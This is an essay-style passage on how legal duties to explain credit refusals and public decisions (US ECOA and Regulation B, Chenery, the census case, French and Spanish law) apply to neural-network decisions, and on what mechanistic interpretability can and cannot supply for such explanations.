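The European rules refer to "the logic involved" in a decision and its "main elements". American credit law and much of the law on decisions by public authorities entitle people to a statement of reasons. But "reasons" does not mean the same thing in all these laws, so a mechanistic account that satisfies one may not satisfy another.

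### The statement of reasons in American credit law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits lenders from discriminating, and a 1976 amendment also requires them to explain refusals. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 1691*, reproduced on OpenJurist, entitles a refused applicant to a statement of the specific reasons. *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, in Consumer Compliance Outlook, quotes legislative history with examples of what applicants should be told, such as that they are new to the area, have just changed jobs or already owe too much.

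Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications* of Regulation B, which the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, a lender normally has 30 days to answer a completed application. If it refuses, it must either give its reasons then or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. The lender can't just say that she fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. So a bank that trusts its network's total score may have a respectable reason for refusing her, but it can't give her low score as its statement of reasons.

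The official commentary, in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds several rules:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The example is the age of her car.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help her.
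- The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short.

These rules suit a mechanistic account quite well. When a loan officer decides, the reasons must come from what she actually reviewed in the file, which is close to requiring her motivating reasons. Explanatory reasons are enough for a scoring system, as they are under the GDPR, because the stated reasons must come from the factors it scored. The nurse could receive a letter that gives "length of residence" as a reason without explaining why it matters.

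### Models that the lender cannot explain

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (May 2022) concludes that lenders may not use algorithms so complex that the lenders can't give specific and accurate reasons for refusing someone. A lender's failure to understand its own method is no defence. A footnote adds that after-the-fact explanation methods, such as LIME and SHAP, only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation. Engineers can do this by editing credit applications or by intervening on the network.

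In a second circular, released in September 2023, the CFPB (2024) said that lenders using its sample checklist cannot just tick the closest reason if it isn't the true one. If an algorithm refuses someone credit because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" is probably inadequate, even if the lender thinks the profession matters because of what it pays. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" is probably too vague.

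A bank could easily make the same mistake with feature labels. Suppose a feature responds to people who work through nursing agencies, and an engineer labels it "unstable income". If the bank copied that label into its letter, it would be giving its own theory of why agency work matters instead of telling the applicant that agency work was the factor.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other documents. It explained in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that it wanted to reduce the burden of compliance and was cutting back its own enforcement. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and made no specific objection to either circular. The Act, the regulation and the commentary, from which the circulars had drawn most of their conclusions, still apply. Lenders now face less risk of CFPB enforcement, however,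 because the CFPB said it would give low priority to enforcement against anyone who departs from the withdrawn guidance.

Applicants can also go to court themselves. In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), decades before the circulars, the lender had written that Fischl's "credit references are insufficient". He argued that its real reasons were his short credit history and the size of the loan relative to his existing debts. The appeal court agreed that the letter was inadequate.

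### Choosing the principal reasons

The commentary accepts various methods for identifying the principal reasons from a score and describes two. In one, the lender compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, and reports the factors on which she fell furthest below that average. Suppose the bank does this with the engineers' original list.

| Label | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
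|---|---|---|---|
| "recent missed payments" | −0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| "income" | +0.4 | +0.9 | 0.5 |
| "short address history" | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Tiny features, together | −0.2 | −0.4 | none |
| Total | −1.2 | +0.1 | 1.3 |

Her income is now the second most important reason for the refusal, although it raised her score. This ranking is correct because people who just passed typically earned more than she did. In the other method, the lender compares her with all applicants. If their averages were −0.3 for missed payments, +0.4 for income and −0.1 for address history, her income would no longer be a reason and her address history would come second.

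Both letters would be lawful, and the same mechanistic account supports both. Nothing inside the network determines whom the bank should compare her with. The first comparison is more useful for learning what she lacks that successful applicants have, and the second for learning what is unusual about her.

### A letter of four reasons for eighty factors

The rules work badly for the network whose refusal depended on eighty small features, sixty of them adverse. Suppose each feature either adds or subtracts 0.03 for every applicant, so that the refused applicant scores −1.20, and that people who just pass score +0.06. On any one feature, she can be at most 0.06 below their average. The four reasons the bank lists can therefore account for at most 0.24 of the 1.26-point gap, or about a fifth. The letter would leave most of the refusal unexplained, even though each reason was accurate and the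 bank chose all four by an approved method.

The bank could list all sixty adverse factors, since four isn't a legal maximum, but the applicant would struggle to learn anything from them. If it argued that none of the sixty is a principal reason, it would have no principal reasons to state, and it can't cite her total score instead. The 2022 circular was about lenders who can't identify the factors, whereas this bank knows every one. A lenient court might accept any four of the largest factors, while a strict one might hold that lenders can't use a system whose refusals have no principal reasons. The strict view fits the purpose of the 1976 amendment better, because under the lenient view an applicant who corrected all four factors in the letter would still be refused.

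If 45 of the features responded to changes that came with her move, a letter that said "recent move" would be more helpful. It is also the kind of reason mentioned in the legislative history. But the lender may report only factors that the system scored. If the network has an internal state that represents the move and activates those features, "recent move" is probably one of the scored factors. If the network only adds up the effects of a new job, a new phone number and a new branch, the bank would be safer naming these separately, even though she would learn less. Which letter is lawful could therefore depend on what the engineers find about the internal state.

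### The second bank after the 2026 rule

On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a rule that makes the accuracy of these letters more important. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) leaves the section on stating reasons unchanged but narrows what counts as discrimination. Regulation B previously recognised an "effects test", which let people challenge a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group and had no legitimate justification. The CFPB now holds that the Act provides for no such test, and that neutral criteria are unlawful only if they work as proxies for a protected characteristic and somebody designed or applied them intending to favour or disadvantage people because of it.

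The second bank's network took 1.3 off a woman's score because of combinations of names and postcodes that indicate her ethnicity. A mechanistic account could show that these combinations work as a proxy for ethnicity, but not that anyone intended this, because training produced the feature and the staff may not know it exists. If the engineers report it and the bank keeps using the network, a court would have to decide whether that amounts to intention. The evidence would then be emails and meeting minutes, which record what people at the bank knew and wanted.

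Even if she has no discrimination claim, she has a claim about the letter. The bank cited her missed payments as the reason, but they lowered her score by only 0.1. Her name and postcode were a principal reason, so the bank had to disclose them.

The bank could not easily avoid this by letting the network approve some people and sending the rest to a loan officer. The commentary covers applicants whose score neither approves nor refuses them but leaves them in a "gray band". If an officer then refuses such an applicant, the reasons must come from both stages. That seems to describe this arrangement, so the officer's sincere reason, the missed payments, would not be enough by itself.

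The new rule took effect on 21 July 2026, but it may not last. *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* (Mondaq, 2026) describes a challenge by fair-housing groups and others, with written arguments due to continue until January 2027. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports a second lawsuit, filed on 29 October by the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association.

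### What a public authority has to state

A lender can refuse credit because of the age of the applicant's car, but a public authority may act only on grounds that its legal powers allow, so its reasons have to do more than identify the factors that counted. France's code on relations between the public and the administration, for example, requires written reasons that set out the considerations of law and fact behind a decision. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues link such duties to a principle of publicity, since people can't evaluate or challenge reasons that haven't been made public.

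Suppose a federal agency may stop a man's disability benefit only if his health has improved enough for him to work. It runs his file through a network, which outputs −1.2, and stops his payments. Engineers find that a feature labelled "recently moved house" contributed most to this score, and they confirm this by intervening on the feature. The agency could explain this to him in plain words. But moving house is not a ground for stopping the benefit, so the agency would be admitting that it had decided on some other basis than the law allows, and would not be giving the kind of reason the law requires.

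If the largest contribution had come from "can walk unaided", the account would at least be about his health. Someone at the agency would still have to establish that he can walk unaided, which the activation doesn't prove, and that this makes him able to work. These are the considerations of fact and law that the agency needs, regardless of what happened inside the network.

### Grounds that the agency gave itself

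The reasons must also come from the authority. In the United States, the leading case is *SEC v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). Managers of a company had bought some of its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission was considering plans to reorganise it. The Commission refused to let them convert these shares on the same terms as other shareholders, citing principles judges had developed about managers' duties. The Supreme Court found that those principles did not justify the refusal. The Commission also defended its order by appealing to its experience of such reorganisations, but the Court would not consider this, because the order had not relied on it. A court must judge an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave when making it.

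The Commission reconsidered and reached the same result for the managers, but this time based it on its experience and the aims of the statute. The Supreme Court upheld the new order in 1947. The Commission could have made the same argument for its first order. The law therefore distinguishes between a good justification that the agency gave and one that somebody could have given.

This is a problem for the view that authorities can justify automated decisions without looking at how they were made. If the benefits agency wrote only that the man's score was too low, its lawyers could not later defend the decision with an argument about his health, however good. An attribution graph drawn up for the trial would not help either, because it was not among the agency's grounds. The agency could decide the case again, and an official could use the graph to find the relevant records, but she would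 have to read them and rely on what they showed.

### Contrived reasons

*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) concerned an agency that gave its own reason for a decision, but not its real one. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census, saying that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Supreme Court held that he had the power to add the question and that the evidence before him could reasonably support doing so. But documents showed that he had wanted the question since early in his tenure, and that his staff had approached other departments for a reason before the Justice Department agreed to make the request. The Court found, by five votes to four, that the stated reason seemed "contrived" and sent the decision back to the agency.

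The judgment supports the idea that a fact about causes can defeat an otherwise adequate justification, and it suggests that a mechanistic account could be used in court to establish such a fact. Suppose the benefits agency tells the man that it stopped his payments because his medical records show an improvement. Engineers then find that suppressing every feature that responds to those records leaves the result unchanged, while suppressing the feature for "recently moved house" reverses it. Like Ross's documents, this finding is evidence that the stated ground played no part in the decision.

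It would not settle the case, though. The Court said that judges can't reject an agency's stated reasons just because it may have had other, unstated ones, so an account in which the medical records took 0.8 off the score and the move took off 0.4 might make no difference. American courts are also normally reluctant to examine how officials reached a decision without strong signs of bad faith, although it isn't clear that this reluctance should protect software, which has no private deliberations for a court to respect. And "contrived" describes what people did, so the word wouldn't apply if the agency's staff sincerely believed that the network had relied on the medical records. The man would do better to argue that the agency had not decided on the ground it gave.

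### Algorithms that the authority cannot explain

French law comes closest to requiring a mechanistic account. In its decision of 12 June 2018 on a new data protection law, France's Constitutional Council allowed authorities to base individual decisions solely on an algorithm if they meet several conditions. The authority must tell the person that it used an algorithm, reconsider the case without relying solely on the algorithm if she appeals, and keep sensitive data out of the algorithm. It must also understand and control the algorithm well enough to explain to her, in detail and intelligibly, how it was applied to her. The Council concluded that an algorithm that can revise its own rules may not be the sole basis of a decision unless the authority controls and validates the changes.

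A network whose weights stay fixed after training doesn't change its rules while it is in use. If the authority retrained it every month on recent cases, the rules would change, and somebody would have to check them. Comparing the accuracy of the old and new versions would show whether the network had improved, but not whether it had started to count moving house against people. A mechanistic account might show this, and it might also supply the explanation that the person is owed. A French decree of 2017 entitles her to ask for the factors the algorithm used and, where relevant, their weighting as applied to her situation.

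These duties are in addition to the duty to state considerations of law and fact. An authority that explained its network perfectly would meet these duties but might still fail to state those considerations.

A Spanish case shows how disclosing a mechanism can help people who were not party to a decision. BOSCO is government software that checks whether a household qualifies for a discount on its electricity bill. Civio, a group that campaigns for public transparency, said the software was wrongly turning down some people and asked for the source code. In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to provide it. Programmers wrote BOSCO's rules, so anyone who can read the code can compare them with the rules in the law. Outsiders could not do this with a network's weights alone, because they would first need researchers to work out what the network computes and would then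 have to trust the researchers' labels.

### Which duties a mechanism can meet

Whether a mechanistic account can meet a duty to state reasons depends mainly on whether the duty concerns what the system did, what people did, or what the law allows.

| Duty | What a mechanistic account can contribute |
|---|---|
| Name the factors that a credit network scored | The factors, once engineers trace features back to entries on the form |
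| Pick out the principal ones | The size of each contribution, but not the choice of comparison |
| Explain how an algorithm treated someone's case, as in France | The explanation, if the authority can put it into plain words |
| Give the real ground and not a contrived one | Evidence for or against the stated ground |
| Avoid intentional discrimination | Evidence of a proxy, but not of anyone's intention |
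| State the facts and the legal power that support a public decision | Nothing that could replace them |
| Decide on grounds that the authority itself gives | Nothing, until an official adopts a ground as her own |

Better interpretability tools would improve the entries about what the system did, for instance by explaining the tiny features, but they would not change the last two entries. Even if engineers could explain every feature that led the benefits agency's network to −1.2, an official would still have to decide whether the man is fit to work.

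## What turning a mechanism into answerable reasons requires

The benefits official could start from the engineers' account of the network, but she would have to add a good deal to it before the man had a reason he could dispute. A bank would have to do the same to turn its list of contributions into reasons for refusing a loan. This takes seven steps, and each can go wrong in a different way.

| Step | Question it answers | How it fails |
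|---|---|---|
| Find the causes by intervening | What changed the output? | A feature was active but made no difference |
| Test the labels with controls | What does each feature respond to? | The label names something that only accompanies the real trigger |
| Restate the causes in the terms of the lending standard | Which facts about the applicant counted? | The wording adds a theory that nobody tested |
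| Supply the premise that these facts ought to count, with evidence | Why should they count? | The bank offers the network's weights as its argument |
| Search what is left over for disqualifying causes | Did anything count that must not? | The letter is true but omits the cause that matters |
| Have a named person or body adopt the reason | Who will defend it, here and in like cases? | Someone signs without being able to refuse |
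| Open the decision to dispute | Can the applicant challenge both the facts and their relevance? | She can correct her file but can't argue with the rule |

### From contributions to a letter

In the bank's original list, missed payments contributed −0.9 to the applicant's score, a short address history −0.5, income +0.4, and about 200 tiny features a combined −0.2. The engineers remove the two labelled features that lowered her score, first separately, then together.

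| Features removed | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | Refusal |
| "recent missed payments" | −0.3 | Refusal |
| "short address history" | −0.7 | Refusal |
| Both | +0.2 | Approval |

Either feature alone would have led the bank to refuse her, so both matter even though removing just one would not change the outcome. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) warn in *PatchLens* that patching one internal state supports only a local claim about that state in that comparison. A bank that removed only the missed-payments feature and saw the refusal stand might wrongly tell her that her payment record made no difference. Its letter has to name both factors and explain that changing only one would not have reversed the refusal.

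Suppose for now that both labels pass their controls. The bank's lending standard is about whether people will repay, so "recent missed payments, −0.9" becomes "you missed three payments in the past year", with the dates and the account. Language models can already do this rewriting. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) reproduces a letter that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to a refused applicant from scores for how much each input had mattered. The letter gets every value, direction and ranking right, but it also tells the applicant that longer loans "significantly increase the perceived risk of default". Although worded like a justification, this only repeats that the loan's length counted against the applicant in the credit model. It gives no evidence that people repay longer loans less often. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) concludes that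 language models are best used to narrate rankings that someone can audit, and should not replace the methods that produce them.

Some systems need less translation. *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026) describes a credit classifier built from ten plain-language features, such as whether someone's revolving debt exceeds 40% of the limit. A loan officer can check that feature against a credit report and dispute it. But according to the paper, the explanations would still need an audit for proxy discrimination before anyone could call them legally valid, so the later steps are needed even when the features are readable.

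The missing premise is what the philosopher Stephen Toulmin called a warrant. In his layout of an argument, a claim rests on data, and a warrant licenses the step from the data to the claim. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) notes that this layout resembles its own list of ten questions that people should be able to answer from the record of a decision. Here the claim is that the bank ought to refuse the loan, and the data are the three missed payments. The network's weight of −0.3 per payment only describes how the network counted them, so it isn't a warrant for the refusal.

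The real warrant is the bank's argument about the risk of default, whose two parts need different support. The claim that such borrowers usually fail to repay needs evidence from the bank's records (perhaps 620 of 1,000 defaulted). The rule against lending to people who probably won't repay is a policy that the bank's directors chose and could change. Toulmin also allows for a rebuttal, a condition under which the warrant doesn't apply, such as a failure of the bank's computer. For the address history, the warrant might be that people who move often are hard to trace. The bank would then have to find out how often it loses touch with borrowers who move.

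Removing the 200 tiny features would raise the score only to −1.0, so they did not decide this case, but they might respond to something the bank must not use. Engineers who can't label them can still change the name on the application and see whether the features' total changes. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) uses this kind of audit on a language model that approves mortgages. It compares applications with Black and White names in each band of credit scores, and looks at the margin of each decision as well as the outcome. If another name moved the tiny features' total from −0.2 to 0, the bank would still refuse the applicant, so an audit that only counted refusals would miss the effect.

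American credit notices are partly meant to prompt this search. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) cites the notices' legislative history for the claim that creditors who must state the basis of their decisions are less likely to discriminate. That can only work if somebody at the bank looks for such causes, because staff won't be ashamed of using a factor they haven't noticed.

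### If the address feature responds to postcode

Now suppose the label "short address history" had failed its controls. An engineer changes the applicant's time at her address from eight months to ten years and keeps her postcode the same. The feature still contributes −0.5. The engineer then restores the eight months and enters a postcode from across town. The contribution becomes zero and, assuming the tiny features don't change in either test, the score rises to −0.7. So the feature responds to the postcode. The mislabelling is understandable if the area is full of short lets, because most of the files that activated the feature would have shown short address histories.

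Every number on the engineers' list is still correct, but the bank can no longer send the same letter.

| Sentence in the letter | After the finding |
|---|---|
| "Our system refused your application automatically." | Stands |
| "Your three missed payments counted most against you." | Stands (−0.9 against −0.5) |
| "Your income counted in your favour." | Stands |
| "Your short time at your address also counted against you." | Withdraw, because her postcode did |
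| "With no missed payments and a longer time at your address, you would have got the loan." | Withdraw, because she would have scored −0.3 |
| "People who move often are hard to trace." | Withdraw as a reason for this refusal |

The last sentence may well be true and might support a sensible policy, but the network never applied that policy to her. If she is the nurse, her reply that her employer always knows where she is would have addressed the wrong reason.

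The bank can truthfully tell her that it would have refused her even without the postcode effect, since she would have scored −0.7. Whether the refusal can stand depends on what is wrong with using postcodes. If they only predict repayment poorly, the missed payments still support the refusal. If they stand in for ethnicity, the bank should decide again without them. It would probably refuse her again because of the missed payments, which is a reason it can defend.

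The finding matters more to one of her neighbours. He has the same postcode and income, has lived at his address for ten years and has never missed a payment. The network scored him −0.3, and the bank refused him. Without the postcode effect, he would score +0.2 and get the loan. If the bank withdraws the postcode as a reason in her case, it has to do the same in his. One mislabelled feature may therefore oblige the bank to reopen many files.

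### Who adopts the reason

Adopting a reason means offering it as one's own, defending it when challenged and applying it to similar cases, as Brandom says of commitments in general. "Three missed payments are enough for a refusal" is therefore too strong for the bank to adopt, because another applicant with three missed payments might have an income that contributes +1.2, score +0.1 and get the loan. The bank could instead say that three missed payments outweigh an income like the refused applicant's.

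The network's developer can answer for the causes and the labels. But it may never have seen this bank's repayment records, and it has no authority to lend, so it can't accept what the reason implies for other applicants. A human reviewer at the bank can read the file and speak to the applicant. Baum and colleagues add that someone others can fittingly blame has an incentive to decide carefully. But a reviewer may be unable to reopen the neighbour's file or have the network changed. The bank as a whole can do both. It should therefore adopt the general rule, and the reviewer should adopt the judgement that the rule fits this applicant.

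If the reviewer sees only a score of −1.2 and a draft letter, her signature adds nothing. She needs to know which features changed the result when engineers removed them, which control tests the labels passed, how much of the score remains unexplained and how the bank treated people with similar files. She also needs time to read the file and the power to approve the loan. To check whether she is doing more than signing, the bank could occasionally give her a letter that cites the wrong factor and count how many she sends back. If nobody told her about the postcode, she adopted the address reason in good faith, so the bank should answer for that mistake.

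Adding a reviewer also makes the decision harder for the applicant to contest. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that when a human has the final say, the person contesting the decision must also understand how that human used the model's recommendation. The letter should therefore explain what the reviewer took from the score and what she judged for herself.

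### Disputing the fact and its relevance

*Record Sufficiency* observes that nobody can contest a rule, an input or an authority that the decision-maker never recorded. The bank's record should therefore contain the payment dates and their source, the rule and the evidence for it, and the name of whoever adopted the rule.

Suppose the applicant shows that a clerk entered someone else's missed payments in her file. While the postcode feature is still in use, correcting the file raises her score to only −0.3, and the bank refuses her again. Once the bank removes that feature, the same correction raises her score to +0.2, and she gets the loan. Her right to correct the facts therefore did little to help her while a factor she didn't know about was also lowering her score.

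She might instead admit that she missed the payments but say that she was in hospital then and has paid on time since. Intervening on the network cannot show whether this is a good answer. Someone at the bank must be able to accept it, and anyone who does should do the same for other applicants who were in hospital.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) distinguishes four levels at which people can contest a decision, and argues that explanations support challenges only at the lowest two, even when combined with human intuition. Stronger challenges need other evidence, such as predictive multiplicity, where equally accurate models disagree about the same person. If six of ten equally accurate networks would have approved the applicant, she has a good argument against relying on the one that refused her, though this doesn't tell her why it did. The paper also bases some challenges on the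 decision-maker's own principles, because most disputes are settled by negotiation rather than in court. Applicants can therefore cite the reasons a bank has adopted when they challenge its decisions, but a bank could avoid such challenges by committing itself to very little.

*Beyond Explanation* (2026) examines 168 legal cases and finds that people needed access to evidence to challenge an algorithmic decision successfully, but that access was often not enough.

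### Principles for designing justifications

Kolarova and Schmude propose four principles for writing justifications for the people whom a system affects:

- Normative: describe the values and aims that guide the system, and not just its workings.
- Argumentative: include the points of view of different people with a stake in it.
- Challengeable: present the case in a way that invites opposition.
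- Relational: fit the justification to who is giving it and who receives it.

They illustrate these with a system that Austria's employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' chances of finding work. Its deployment stopped in 2020. One sample sheet gives arguments for and against the view that a wrong rating could harm the jobseeker. Another lists the ethical principles that the institution said it had followed. Kolarova and Schmude suggest adding a sheet on whether the system meets those principles in practice.

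The sheet with arguments on both sides would help a jobseeker think about the system, but she can't hold the agency to any of them unless it says which ones it accepts. The list of principles is more useful for holding the agency to account, provided that the agency adopts them and somebody checks that the system complies. Kolarova and Schmude warn that justifications without explanations to back them up can satisfy readers while the system discriminates. They also think that institutions should be responsible for checking whether decisions are legitimate, and that affected people need simple ways to trigger a review. The bank or a regulator should run the control that exposed the postcode, because the applicant could hardly have run it herself.

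Kolarova and Schmude leave testing their sheets on people to future work. The nearest evidence they cite is a 2019 project by Lee and colleagues, in which people affected by a system for distributing donated food helped decide which values should come first. The participants became more willing to accept decisions that sent donations elsewhere. This shows that taking part can increase acceptance, which is different from being able to spot a bad decision.

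### Attempts to explain mechanisms to non-experts

Much recent work automates describing a mechanism in words. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) report that a researcher may need one or two hours to group and name the features in a single attribution graph. They had a language model do this for about five cents on small graphs. It found the hidden middle step in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas, and suppressing the features it had grouped made the right answer less likely. On arithmetic, however, its labels were too coarse to capture the structure that researchers already knew about. They may also be too coarse for credit decisions, which, like arithmetic, may depend on many small amounts.

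Automatic descriptions can compete with human ones. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scored descriptions by how well another model could use them to predict the behaviour of a group of features. Human and automatic descriptions were about equally useful for predicting what activated the features (0.78 and 0.77, where 1 is perfect), and the automatic ones were more useful for predicting the features' effect on the output (0.81 against 0.65). In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026), language models formed hypotheses about the parts of 84 circuits, most of them artificial, and tested those hypotheses by intervening on the circuits. The explanations were useful, but no model was best throughout.

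These scores measure whether a description fits the mechanism, not whether an applicant could use it. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) reports that 45 of 46 items in its plain-language overviews of circuits matched the underlying analysis. A check like this catches a model that misreports the analysis, but an overview that repeated a wrong label from the analysis, such as "short address history", would pass. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls mechanistic interpretability "not yet a compliance instrument" and lists researchers as its audience.

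Two studies tested mechanistic tools on lay people. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write the instructions for an emotional support chatbot. About half saw a chart, drawn from the model's activations, of how empathetic, sycophantic or truthful the chatbot was likely to be. Those who saw it rated it as very helpful and trusted their chatbot more than the others (5.60 against 5.13 out of 7). But they were no more confident about predicting unintended behaviour, and they designed much the same chatbots.

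It isn't clear that this extra trust in the chatbots was justified. In the researchers' own checks, the score for making things up followed the intended level only weakly. The chart helped one participant, who had asked for honesty, saw that the chart gave it little weight, and then received false information from the chatbot. But the general result should worry a bank, because a chart of features might reassure refused applicants without helping them find mistakes.

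Lincroft and colleagues gave people more control with a tool that lets users drag an internal state from one prompt to another and watch the answer change, for example from Rome to Paris. In a study of 61 people with no formal background in AI, they compared it with a popular tool that teaches how language models are built. Users of the new tool correctly answered an average of 7.44 of 13 questions about language models, against 8.66 for users of the popular one, a difference too uncertain to show which tool taught more. But 21 of the 32 people using the new tool wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of the 29 using the popular one.

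That willingness to experiment is encouraging, because disputing a decision partly means asking what would have happened if the facts had been different. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) similarly found that lay people learned about a model by adjusting its internal concepts, but cautioned that seeking out explanations this way may not be practical for everyone. People also need some way to judge what they find. In an earlier workshop that Lincroft and colleagues ran for 13 philosophy graduate students, some said they trusted the method because of the people teaching it rather than its results.

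Neither the chatbot designers nor the people dragging internal states had been refused anything. A more relevant experiment would give refused applicants either a mechanistic list or a letter stating an adopted reason and its evidence. Some of the lists and letters would contain a planted mistake, such as someone else's missed payments or a factor that should not count, and the researchers would measure how many people in each group challenged that mistake.
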